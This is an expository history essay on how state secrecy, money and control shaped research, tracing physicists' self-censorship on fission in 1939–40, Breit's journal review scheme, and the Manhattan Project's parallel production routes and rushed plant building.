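# Securitised research programmes: what the Manhattan Project and its successors did to openness, secrecy and the pace of science

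## What is a securitised research programme?

A securitised research programme is research that a state treats as a matter of national survival and therefore funds, directs and keeps secret. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Soviet Union ran its own nuclear programme on similar lines, and government code-making agencies have worked this way for most of their existence. When a new technology seems likely to decide the balance of power, someone usually proposes a "Manhattan Project" for it, and in recent years that technology has been artificial intelligence (AI).

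People who propose such programmes tend to believe that they are fast. Others believe that science moves fastest in the open, and that a state slows research down by making it secret. Both sides can cite real cases, partly because they are often thinking about different features of these programmes and about the pace of different people's work.

### How open science works

Open science is research whose results scientists publish so that anyone can check and build on them. A physicist who finds something writes it up and sends it to a journal, whose editor usually asks other specialists whether the work is sound. Once the paper appears, rivals can repeat the experiment, find mistakes or extend the work. Results can spread quickly, as in the winter of 1938–39, when news of nuclear fission travelled from a Berlin laboratory to a physics conference in Washington in about five weeks.

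The classic account of what holds this system together comes from an American sociologist, Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*. He named four norms that scientists feel bound by:

- **Universalism:** scientists judge a claim by impersonal tests, so the nationality, race or rank of the person making it counts for nothing.
- **Communism** (Merton put the word in quotation marks himself): findings belong to the whole community, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition.
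- **Disinterestedness:** scientists may be as selfish as anyone, but the institution makes honest work the profitable kind.
- **Organised scepticism:** scientists suspend judgement until the evidence is in, and exempt no belief from scrutiny.

The second norm bears most directly on secrecy, which Merton called its "antithesis". He argued that a scientist's only property in a discovery is the credit for making it first, and that this credit depends on publication, so ambitious scientists have a reason to publish. His example is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist who left important discoveries unpublished. Cavendish was admired for his talent, and perhaps for his modesty, but also suspected of being antisocial.

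Publication also makes checking possible. Merton thought fraud was virtually absent from science, which few would say today. He found no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people, so he credited the scrutiny of fellow experts. Such scrutiny plausibly deters fraud, even if fraud was never that rare. When a report is secret, only the few people with permission to read it can catch its errors.

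These are ideals, and critics later proposed "counternorms" to describe how scientists often behave. Merton himself saw that the ideals can give way to commerce and war. A patent gives its owner exclusive rights, often including the right to leave an invention unused, which conflicts with common ownership of knowledge. In 1914, ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a nationalist manifesto, and researchers on both sides began to disparage the enemy's science. A state that wants secrecy from its scientists in wartime can therefore appeal to a loyalty many of them already feel.

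### What securitisation means

Securitisation means treating an issue as an "existential threat" and using that threat to justify "actions outside the normal bounds of political procedure". This wording comes from the standard statement of the theory, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, as quoted in Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*. Whoever presents the issue as a threat is the securitising actor, and the thing supposedly in danger is the referent object. Presenting an issue this way is only a "securitising move", which succeeds if an audience accepts both the threat and the remedy. Desecuritisation is the reverse process, in which an issue returns to ordinary political bargaining.

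The origin of the atomic bomb partly fits this scheme. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the refugee physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany was probably working on them. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history (Gosling 2010), the economist Alexander Sachs took the warning to the White House on 11 October and found the president noncommittal, but Roosevelt came round over breakfast the next morning.

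So there was an actor, a threat and a country to protect, but the audience was one man. Much of the theory concerns speeches that sway a public, and the public cannot be the audience for a programme it has never heard of. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a review of the field, uses a more helpful term, the "enabling audience", for whoever's assent gives the actor power to proceed. In a secret programme this may be a president and a handful of officials, in which case nobody outside that circle can dispute the threat.

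A field can be securitised even if the threat is not real. Securitisation theorists study how people come to treat something as a danger, and leave open whether they are right. Gosling reports that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, yet Allied fears persisted until an intelligence mission in 1944. Szilard could not have known in 1939 that Germany would make so little progress. Securitising a field may be reasonable even if the belief behind it turns out to be false. The Copenhagen scholars still regarded securitisation as generally undesirable, because it leaves less room for argument.

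Some of their successors reject the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics and pay more attention to routine practices than to dramatic speeches. This seems right for research, since a field can become securitised gradually, through measures such as grant contract clauses and background checks. Even in the atomic case, Gosling writes, "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project." The first federal outlay after Roosevelt's breakfast was $6,000.

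### Four things that come apart

Securitised programmes tend to combine four things. *Secrecy* restricts who may know the results. *Money* means a large budget and the freedom to spend it quickly. *State command* means that officials choose the goals and deadlines that researchers or firms would otherwise choose. *Control over people* covers who may work on the project, what they may say and sometimes where they live. A government can use any one of these without the others, as a rough comparison shows.

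| Programme | Secrecy | Money | State command | Control over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Near total | Very large, public | Army | Strong: clearances, closed sites |
| Wartime radar (US) | High during the war | Large, public | Partial: civilian scientists under government contract | Moderate: clearances, but much work stayed at universities |
| Apollo | Low | Very large, public | Civilian agency (NASA) | Weak: mostly ordinary employment |
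| British government cryptography | Near total, for decades | Small for the research itself | Full: state employees | Strong: lasting legal duty of silence |
| Today's AI firms | Mixed and commercial: some withhold their models, others release them | Very large, mostly private | Limited: executives decide | Weak: contracts, and staff may leave |

These are judgements of degree, and a historian of any one programme could dispute the wording, but the differences between the rows are large. Apollo is evidence that a large state project can be quick without being secret, since NASA landed people on the Moon about eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, and did so on live television. British cryptography had the secrecy and the state employees but nothing like a crash budget. The AI firms already have the money and a good deal of secrecy. A government that took one over would change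 the last two columns most, though it would probably tighten the first as well.

### How a state keeps research secret

Governments rely on three devices. Classification is a legal order that only authorised people may see certain information. A security clearance is official permission to see classified information, which a person receives after a background check. Compartmentalisation divides a secret project so that each worker learns only what the job requires. (American law later went further for nuclear weapons with a category called Restricted Data, which makes information secret from the moment it exists.)

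A chemist in the wartime effort to enrich uranium might have worked on barriers, membranes with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. One enrichment method pumped a corrosive uranium gas through them. Their specification was classified, so she could not publish it or discuss it at home, but her clearance allowed her to read it. Because the project was compartmentalised, she would have known the size of the holes and the nature of the gas, but not how many barriers the plant would use or what the product was for.

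If the chemist working on the membrane turns out to be a spy, the enemy learns how to make a membrane and little else. However, if she finds a material that lasts twice as long but separates the gas slightly less well, she can't tell whether it is an improvement, because that depends on the design of the whole plant, which belongs to another compartment. She must either find someone who is allowed to know both halves of the problem or guess. The chemist is hypothetical, but such ignorance was fairly common. Gosling reports that many people on the project found out what they had been working on when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

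### Three effects on pace

Whether secrecy "slows science" is at least three questions, because a secrecy measure can affect the programme itself, its rivals and everyone else's research, and may slow some of these while speeding up others.

Secrecy can slow a country's weapons programme and still widen its lead over a rival. Suppose that with open publication one country would finish a weapon in four years and its rival would finish the same weapon in five. If the first country imposes secrecy, its own scientists lose six months repeating work their colleagues have already done, while the rival loses two years because it has to discover everything for itself. The first country would then finish in four and a half years and the rival in seven, so the lead would grow from one year to two and a half. A government at war would probably accept the delay in exchange for the longer lead.

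But suppose the rival has excellent physicists of its own, or an informant in the laboratory, and loses only three months. Secrecy then shortens the lead it was meant to protect, from a year to nine months. Whether secrecy lengthens or shortens the lead depends on how much the rival needed to read the other side's papers, which is difficult to know in advance and not much easier to establish afterwards.

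This arithmetic leaves out the third effect, which falls on people outside both programmes. Researchers lose results they might have used for medicine, industry or plain curiosity, and they lose colleagues if the state has drafted the best people in the field. Society loses the later inventions that would have built on those results. Outsiders may also gain, because a well-funded programme can produce instruments and trained staff that benefit them once the state releases them. The losses are harder to count than the gains, because there is no record of the experiments researchers would have thought of if they had seen the withheld papers.

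### Why cause is hard to establish

A comparison of a field's pace before and after the state became involved is confounded when other possible causes changed at the same time, because the outcome alone cannot show which change was responsible.

June 1940 is a good example. Roosevelt approved a new body, the National Defense Research Committee, under the science administrator Vannevar Bush, and it took over the government's uranium work. In Gosling's account, the reorganisation gave nuclear research better access to money and removed the military members from the uranium committee. Bush also barred foreign-born scientists from membership and blocked further publication on uranium. Thus money, command, control over people and secrecy all shifted in a single reform. (Command moved away from the armed forces on this occasion, which is not what one would expect.)

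Scientists were still complaining in early 1941 that the work was too slow. Secrecy and the exclusion of foreigners may have been holding it back, but the reason may also have been that the budget was still small, or that no one had yet shown a bomb to be practical. Gosling's narrative best fits the last explanation. He places the turning point in July 1941, when a British report, building on calculations by the refugee physicists Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, estimated that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Bush and his deputy James Conant then strengthened the uranium committee, notably by adding Enrico Fermi, an Italian. The policy on foreigners therefore loosened just as the commitment grew, which a simple before-and-after comparison would miss.

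War is another complication, because it causes the secrecy and also makes people work harder. There is also a selection problem, since states spend heavily on fields that already look close to a result, and some of these would have advanced quickly anyway.

Sometimes one component also works through another. Gosling calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" for the Manhattan Project, because it let managers take decisions with "little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". That is very nearly the 1998 definition of securitisation. If secrecy sped the project up by keeping the budget away from public argument, then part of the money's effect was due to secrecy, and the two effects can't be cleanly separated.

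Even a delay that historians can document may not have mattered. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, points out that the scientists' contribution was crucial but was one of many critical components. A physicist who lost a month to security rules delayed the bomb only if the rest of the project was waiting for that physicist rather than, say, for a factory.

To judge a measure's effect, we need to know what would have happened without it. Merton raised a version of this question with readers who noticed that kings had founded fine academies. He allowed that science can grow under many kinds of regime, but said the question of "the ratio of scientific achievement to scientific potentialities" remained. Nobody can rerun 1940 with the journals open, so the better evidence comes from cases where one component changed and the others mostly stayed the same, as when a patent office bars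 some inventors from publishing but allows similar ones to, or when a secret agency and open universities work on the same mathematical problem without knowing it.

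## How did nuclear physicists come to stop publishing?

American physicists stopped publishing on uranium before their government had spent much money on the subject or given them any orders about it. Their first attempt began and failed in the spring of 1939, but a second, started a year later, lasted until the end of the war. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian of physics Spencer Weart reconstructs both attempts from letters, cables and interviews.

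### Why the number of neutrons mattered

Neutrons are uncharged particles found in the nuclei of nearly all atoms. When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split and release energy, a process called fission. A single fission releases very little energy by everyday standards, so an explosion needs a chain reaction, in which neutrons from each fission split more nuclei.

Suppose each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction *p* of them cause another fission. The rest escape from the material or are absorbed without causing fission. Each fission leads to *k* = ν × *p* fissions in the next generation. If *k* is 0.9, the reaction dies out, and 10,000 fissions fall to about two after eighty generations. If *k* is 2, a single fission grows to about 10²⁴ over the same eighty generations, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

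Since *p*, the fraction of neutrons that split another nucleus, cannot be more than 1, a chain reaction is impossible unless ν, the number of neutrons released per fission, is above 1. If each fission releases two neutrons, more than half of them must split another nucleus, but if it releases three and a half, fewer than a third need to. So in early 1939 physicists first wanted to know whether fission released neutrons at all, and then how many.

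A high enough number of neutrons per fission was necessary for a bomb but not sufficient, because more than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. A bomb also required either concentrated uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily, or plutonium, which nobody had yet discovered.

### Szilard's appeal

Szilard had worried about this longer than anyone. As a refugee in England in 1933, he realised that some element might sustain a chain reaction, though he did not know which. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.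 They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

The discovery of fission gave Szilard the element he had been looking for. By January 1939 he was in New York, where Fermi had just arrived at Columbia University, and he asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that fission work should stay secret. According to Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

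On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading French nuclear physicist. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on a policy, but he made no definite request. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, and did not mention secrecy. Joliot's group had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if they waited. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in the journal *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

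Szilard and Walter Zinn had seen those neutrons at Columbia on 3 March, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with $2,000 borrowed from a friend. Fermi's team found them too. The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to withhold the work. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would go along with a majority, and he asked the journal to delay publication.

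When the French note reached them, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that Joliot had not yet published the crucial number. He also thought Joliot would soon have to agree to secrecy, because the Americans could read French results without sharing their own. His argument overlooked the credit that a group gains by publishing while its rivals keep quiet. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

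While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends tried to organise the other physicists. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban to propose that authors keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promptly promised support. Niels Bohr doubted both that a bomb was feasible and that anyone could keep such a secret, but he agreed to try. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington joined as well, and Szilard's circle recruited John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. The plan still needed, above all, the agreement of the Paris group.

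### The French refusal

Joliot's team replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news agency had already reported neutron work by Richard Roberts in Washington. This was a misunderstanding, as Roberts had found neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled back to explain, but Joliot replied that he favoured publishing immediately.

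Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's first public account of the bomb project, attributed the French refusal to a letter that had appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart found that the French had several other reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team expected nuclear power long before any weapon, and feared they would struggle to get money for it if others published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two Central European refugees on the fringe of Columbia physics, and they thought private copies would reach Germany anyway. On 19 April Joliot wrote to Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it could only work if it covered every laboratory able to study the question.

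The French had a reasonable case, given what they knew. Physicists then pictured a bomb as many tons of natural uranium, and that design would never have worked.

On 22 April *Nature* published the team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about two and a half, so their error made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper may have prompted Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences too.

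Weart judged that the plan had come "within an inch of success", which is perhaps generous. Only Columbia and Paris were doing this kind of experiment, so an agreement between them might have gained some months. But Columbia was itself divided, and Pegram released the American papers without knowing how much support Szilard's friends had gathered. According to Szilard, a false report of a leak also influenced Pegram. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew the Columbia results, and concluded that they were no longer secret. In fact, Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence.

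### The second attempt

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States, which was still neutral, continued. Szilard hoped that the president's new uranium committee, led by Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards, would address this. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who held back papers, since they had not yet made their names. The committee took no action, and in April 1940 an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

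By then Szilard, the chief advocate of secrecy, had begun withholding his own work. In February he sent Tate detailed calculations for a reactor made of uranium and graphite, and asked him not to print them until further notice. He wanted to protect the results, but he also used the threat of publishing them to get the government's attention. He and Einstein let the White House know that the paper would appear unless the government asked him to withhold it and took some action on uranium.

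The next result, on graphite, mattered more. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. The moderator must also absorb very few neutrons, since each one it absorbs lowers *p*. Graphite, a form of carbon, was a promising candidate if it absorbed few enough. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured its absorption and found it extremely small. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper and called the request absurd, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard, and Fermi did not publish it.

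In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238 would turn, inside a reactor, into a new element capable of fission, now called plutonium. Because plutonium differs chemically from uranium, separating the two is far easier than separating two isotopes of uranium. Turner agreed to delay publication, though he grumbled that he could not see the guiding principle when the newspapers had just given so much space to uranium isotopes.

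Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had produced element 93, now called neptunium, which is the first step on Turner's route to plutonium. They had not noticed the connection with fission, but other physicists had, and some as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

How much the letter gave away is debatable. On 3 May Nishina, Yasaki and colleagues (1940) had written from Tokyo about their own search for element 93, which they believed they had made but could not detect. In July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who may or may not have seen the Berkeley letter, suggested to the German army that a reactor could breed a new fissionable element. Several groups were close to the idea, and withholding publication in one journal would probably have delayed them only a little.

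### Breit's committee

The protests helped to settle the matter in America. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner, had already proposed a censorship committee within the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. He now wrote to journal editors, asking them to send him a copy of any paper they were unsure about printing, either directly or through Luther Eisenhart, who chaired the parent committee. For uranium papers, Breit usually posted copies to a small panel that included Briggs, Pegram and Wigner, then told the editor what they had decided. The panel let harmless papers through and withheld the rest, which could still circulate privately among a limited number of researchers. *The Academy in World War II*, the National Academy of Sciences' official history, puts the number of cooperating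 journals at 237 within a year, in every field bearing on defence.

Smyth described the journal scheme as "purely voluntary", and no law required it, although Bush had acted against uranium publications that June. The Army's stricter system of dividing up knowledge came later.

The scheme still had to address Merton's point that scientists earn credit by publishing. Breit told editors that he expected the papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The promise held for the most famous of them. Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues submitted their letter on plutonium in January 1941, and a second letter in March confirmed the discovery. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published After World War II* (2024) recounts how Tate sent eighteen withheld letters and articles to press in March 1946. A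 note printed with the first plutonium letter, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (1946), records that it was received on 28 January 1941 and that its authors withheld it voluntarily. Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

In November 1940 Blackett sent the Royal Society four British papers on uranium fission that had not been published because of secrecy, and admitted that he had forgotten about them for some months. The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007) reported that they were rediscovered 66 years later.

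War work soon absorbed so many physicists that Breit's panel received almost no papers. Time's *Science Hush Hushed* (1942) reported that technical journals had shrunk by up to half, and that nearly three in four physicists were working on military problems, up from one in four a year earlier. So some papers were missing from the journals because censors held them back, and others because the physicists who would have written them were doing war work.

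### Did the graphite secret hold Germany back?

Fermi's withheld measurement of neutron absorption in graphite is the secret most likely to have affected the war. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, an outstanding German experimentalist, reported a value more than twice as high, probably because his graphite contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. His result implied that a graphite reactor would not run on natural uranium. The German project turned to heavy water, in which a rare, heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's value "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

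In a roughly similar case, Halban and Kowarski, who had escaped to England, also overestimated carbon's absorption of neutrons. Unlike Bothe, they were on the Allied side and could eventually check their result against Fermi's. The silence hurt the Allies too, because the British went on regarding carbon as an unlikely moderator.

Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, disputes the story that a single mistake doomed it. German scientists knew about impurities. In 1941 the physicist Wilhelm Hanle reported on boron and cadmium in carbon. Walker says army officials understood that purer graphite might work but judged it too expensive, given that Norway could supply heavy water. If he is right, the missing number was not the main obstacle.

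Both probably had some effect. Officials would have found it easier to justify the cost of purification if a rival had already published proof that clean graphite worked. But even with a running reactor, Germany would still have needed a large industry to make and extract plutonium. The silence plausibly made a German reactor slower and more expensive to build. Showing that it denied Germany a bomb would take much more evidence than the graphite figure.

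### What Flerov saw in the journals

In the Soviet Union, however, the silence drew attention to the work. In 1940 two young physicists there, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium occasionally splits without being hit by a neutron. The *Physical Review* printed their report, but no American responded, which was odd for such an interesting finding. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh. He found almost nothing on fission, and the names of the field's leading physicists no longer appeared. He concluded that the work had become secret because someone was trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

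Flerov was right about 1942, but the journals were a poor guide to the size of the American effort. By Smyth's figures, the government had approved only sixteen uranium projects by November 1941, worth about $300,000 in total, when one radar laboratory already had a budget of several million. For most of the period Flerov was reading about, the physicists' silence concealed a small programme, which the government decided to enlarge only in December 1941.

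His letter may not have changed much, since Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on the bomb. But his reasoning points to a weakness in withholding all research on a subject. A specialist who notices the gap can infer that others take the subject seriously, even if he learns nothing about how to build the weapon. In this case even a non-specialist could have known about the gap, because Time had reported the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications.

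### Why silence held the second time

At Columbia, Szilard asked for secrecy in both 1939 and 1940, and Fermi objected both times, but Pegram decided to publish in 1939 and to withhold results in 1940. By 1940 Europe was at war and the French and British had stopped publishing, so Americans who withheld a discovery were much less likely to see physicists in Paris publish it first. The danger also seemed more real. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

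The second scheme was also easier to run. In 1939 Szilard's friends had to negotiate by cable and get rival laboratories in four countries to trust one another, and one refusal was enough to break the agreement. Breit needed the cooperation only of American editors, and nearly all the important physics papers in the country passed through Tate's office. Breit could also write on behalf of a respected national body. His promise of credit probably helped, but it can't fully explain his success, because Weisskopf had offered the French much the same protection and they still refused.

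Breit's scheme also relied less on authors to recognise a dangerous result. McMillan and Abelson had published the first step towards plutonium because they did not connect it with fission. Under the scheme, an editor who had doubts about such a paper could send it to people who would see the connection.

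## What made the Manhattan Project fast?

Breit's panel had run short of papers because physicists were leaving for war work. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Roosevelt created in June 1941 with Vannevar Bush as its director, paid for much of that work. Bush mostly signed contracts with universities and companies instead of using government laboratories. The contractors kept their own staff and buildings, while OSRD chose the problems and paid the costs. Over the war it spent roughly half a billion dollars this way, on radar, penicillin and much else. It also ran the uranium research until 1942.

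A bomb would need factories, which OSRD had no experience of building. According to Gosling, Bush arranged for the Army's Corps of Engineers to take over site selection, engineering and the supply of materials, while OSRD kept university research and pilot plants. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942. Its first commander was cautious and delayed buying an excellent site in Tennessee. On 17 September the Army gave the whole project to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had acted to get the site and won a higher priority for scarce materials. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, a week short of three years after the District was set up.

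### How big it was

Gosling puts spending by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for the US Congress, gives the same sum for 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 prices. In its peak year the project took 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 prices, against some $3.3 trillion for the American war as a whole. The project therefore took about 0.6 per cent of American war spending, less than the B-29, the aircraft that dropped the bomb.

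The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, by Gosling's figures. Turnover was high, so perhaps half a million worked on it at some point, few of them physicists. About 80 per cent of the money went on plants to make uranium-235 and plutonium, and only about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Most of the job was therefore industrial construction, so explaining the project's speed largely means explaining how the plants were built so quickly.

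(One popular statistic is doubtful. Gosling repeats a claim that the Tennessee site, Oak Ridge, used a seventh of all the electricity generated in the country. APS's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* calls this improbable, given how hard the rest of American industry was running.)

### Four routes to bomb material

By the spring of 1942 there were four serious ways to make material for a bomb, and nobody knew which would work. Three separated uranium-235 from uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically alike and differ in weight by just over 1 per cent, so a plant had to exploit that difference over and over.

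Electromagnetic separation, Ernest Lawrence's method, sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so they land in a separate collector. Each machine could enrich uranium a good deal in one pass but handled very little at a time, so the plant needed hundreds of them.

Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium hexafluoride gas through the porous barriers described earlier, and lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. A molecule containing uranium-235 weighs 349 units and one containing uranium-238 weighs 352. Speed varies with the inverse square root of weight, so one pass raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most √(352/349), or 1.0043. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Reaching 90 per cent means raising the ratio about 1,240-fold, which would take more than 1,600 passes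 even if every pass achieved that maximum. A real plant would need more because no barrier is perfect, and in 1942 nobody had even an adequate one.

The third separation method was the centrifuge, which spins the gas so that the heavier molecules drift outwards. In the fourth route, a nuclear reactor (then called a pile) would turn uranium-238 into plutonium, as Turner had predicted, and chemists would extract the plutonium, so no isotopes had to be separated. That meant building an industrial reactor before anyone had run an experimental one, and then scaling up Seaborg's laboratory chemistry about a billion times.

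On 23 May 1942 Bush's advisers recommended pushing ahead with all four methods. Conant gave the reasoning in a letter to Bush, quoted in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011). The methods looked equally promising, but one might take six months or a year longer than another, so whoever dropped some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

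Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, later defined this practice as pursuing two or more distinct approaches to a task when success with any one would be enough. If three routes each have an even, independent chance of delivering in time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (½)³, or seven in eight. Each added route raises that chance by less, and economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded in the 1950s that more than three or four routes were seldom worth the money.

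The routes were not really independent, though. In July 1943 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated. That made every route less likely to finish in time.

In November 1942 the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge because the test machines kept shaking apart, and decided to take the other three methods of producing bomb material straight to full scale.

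### Building before the science was ready

On 5 October 1942 Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate of the material needed for a bomb was. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 per cent, but they told him the estimate was right within a factor of ten. In a memoir excerpted in Isegoria's *Nothing would be more fatal to success than to try to arrive* (2025), he compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests. That same afternoon he and the scientists settled on helium to cool the plutonium reactors, but within three months they had changed to water.

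Groves thought a wrong decision was better than none, because somebody could correct it while construction went ahead. So he ordered the chemical company DuPont to start designing the plutonium works on 1 December 1942, the day before Fermi's experimental pile in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction. For both uranium plants, Groves and his advisers skipped the pilot plant, a small version that engineers normally build to find faults before they commit to the large one.

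The electromagnetic plant shows the problems this caused. Workers broke ground in February 1943, a month before the engineers had settled the design, and were soon building faster than draughtsmen could produce blueprints. Copper was short, so the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets. When operators started the first set of machines that autumn, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnet coils. Groves shut the set down on 15 December. The first four sets did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

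A pilot plant would probably have revealed the bad oil and weak welds sooner. But building and running one might easily have taken more than four months, and the full plant would have started only afterwards. In effect the engineers used the first production machines as their pilot plant, which was extravagant but probably saved time.

DuPont was more careful with plutonium. It built a small reactor and chemical works at Oak Ridge while it was preparing the big site at Hanford, in Washington state. Work there showed, for instance, that the chemical chosen to carry plutonium through the Hanford process was unsuitable for one stage, in time for the engineers to substitute another.

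DuPont also left room for error by giving the Hanford reactors many more fuel tubes than the calculations required. Some scientists, who were in a hurry, objected that this was wasteful and too cautious. On 27 September 1944 the first reactor started up, ran for about three hours and began to lose power. By the next evening it had stopped. The reaction was producing xenon-135, a gas that strongly absorbs neutrons, and the reactor started again only once the xenon had decayed. Operators overcame the problem by loading the spare tubes with uranium. Without those tubes, DuPont would have had to rebuild a radioactive reactor or start another, which would have slowed the project.

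### The summer of 1944

Los Alamos had planned to build gun-type bombs, which fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to form a mass large enough for an explosive chain reaction. The designers gave priority to the plutonium version because plutonium was harder to design for, and a gun that worked for it would need only minor changes for uranium.

The difficulty was spontaneous fission, which Flerov and Petrzhak had found in uranium in 1940. If a nucleus splits by itself while the two pieces are still approaching, its neutrons can start the chain reaction early. The pieces then melt or blow apart, and the bomb fizzles.

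The first plutonium samples were tiny amounts made in a cyclotron, a laboratory machine, and their spontaneous fission rate seemed acceptable. In April 1944 Los Alamos received plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor and measured a rate five times as high. As Seaborg had warned, plutonium-239 that stays in a reactor can absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously far more often. Chemists could not remove the plutonium-240 because it is the same element. Separating it by weight would have required another plant like those at Oak Ridge, and the plutonium route was supposed to avoid that work. On 17 July the project's leaders abandoned the plutonium gun.

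The uranium side was doing badly too. The electromagnetic plant was producing too little, and the half-mile-long diffusion plant still had no satisfactory barrier. Lenfle notes that the project had a bomb design it lacked the material for, and another material it had no design for. After two years and most of a huge budget, none of the parallel approaches had succeeded.

Oppenheimer's answer was implosion, in which explosives arranged around a ball of plutonium squeeze it inwards until it is dense enough to explode. This happens far faster than a gun can shoot two pieces together, so a stray neutron is much less likely to arrive at the wrong moment. But the squeeze has to be almost perfectly even, and nobody had done anything like it.

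Seth Neddermeyer had been working on implosion at Los Alamos since 1943, with low priority and poor results. Late that year the mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that a faster, more violent implosion would be more even and need less plutonium, which won Oppenheimer's interest. So when the gun design failed, a small group already had some experience with implosion. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around it in about two weeks, with one division for the explosives and another for the bomb itself.

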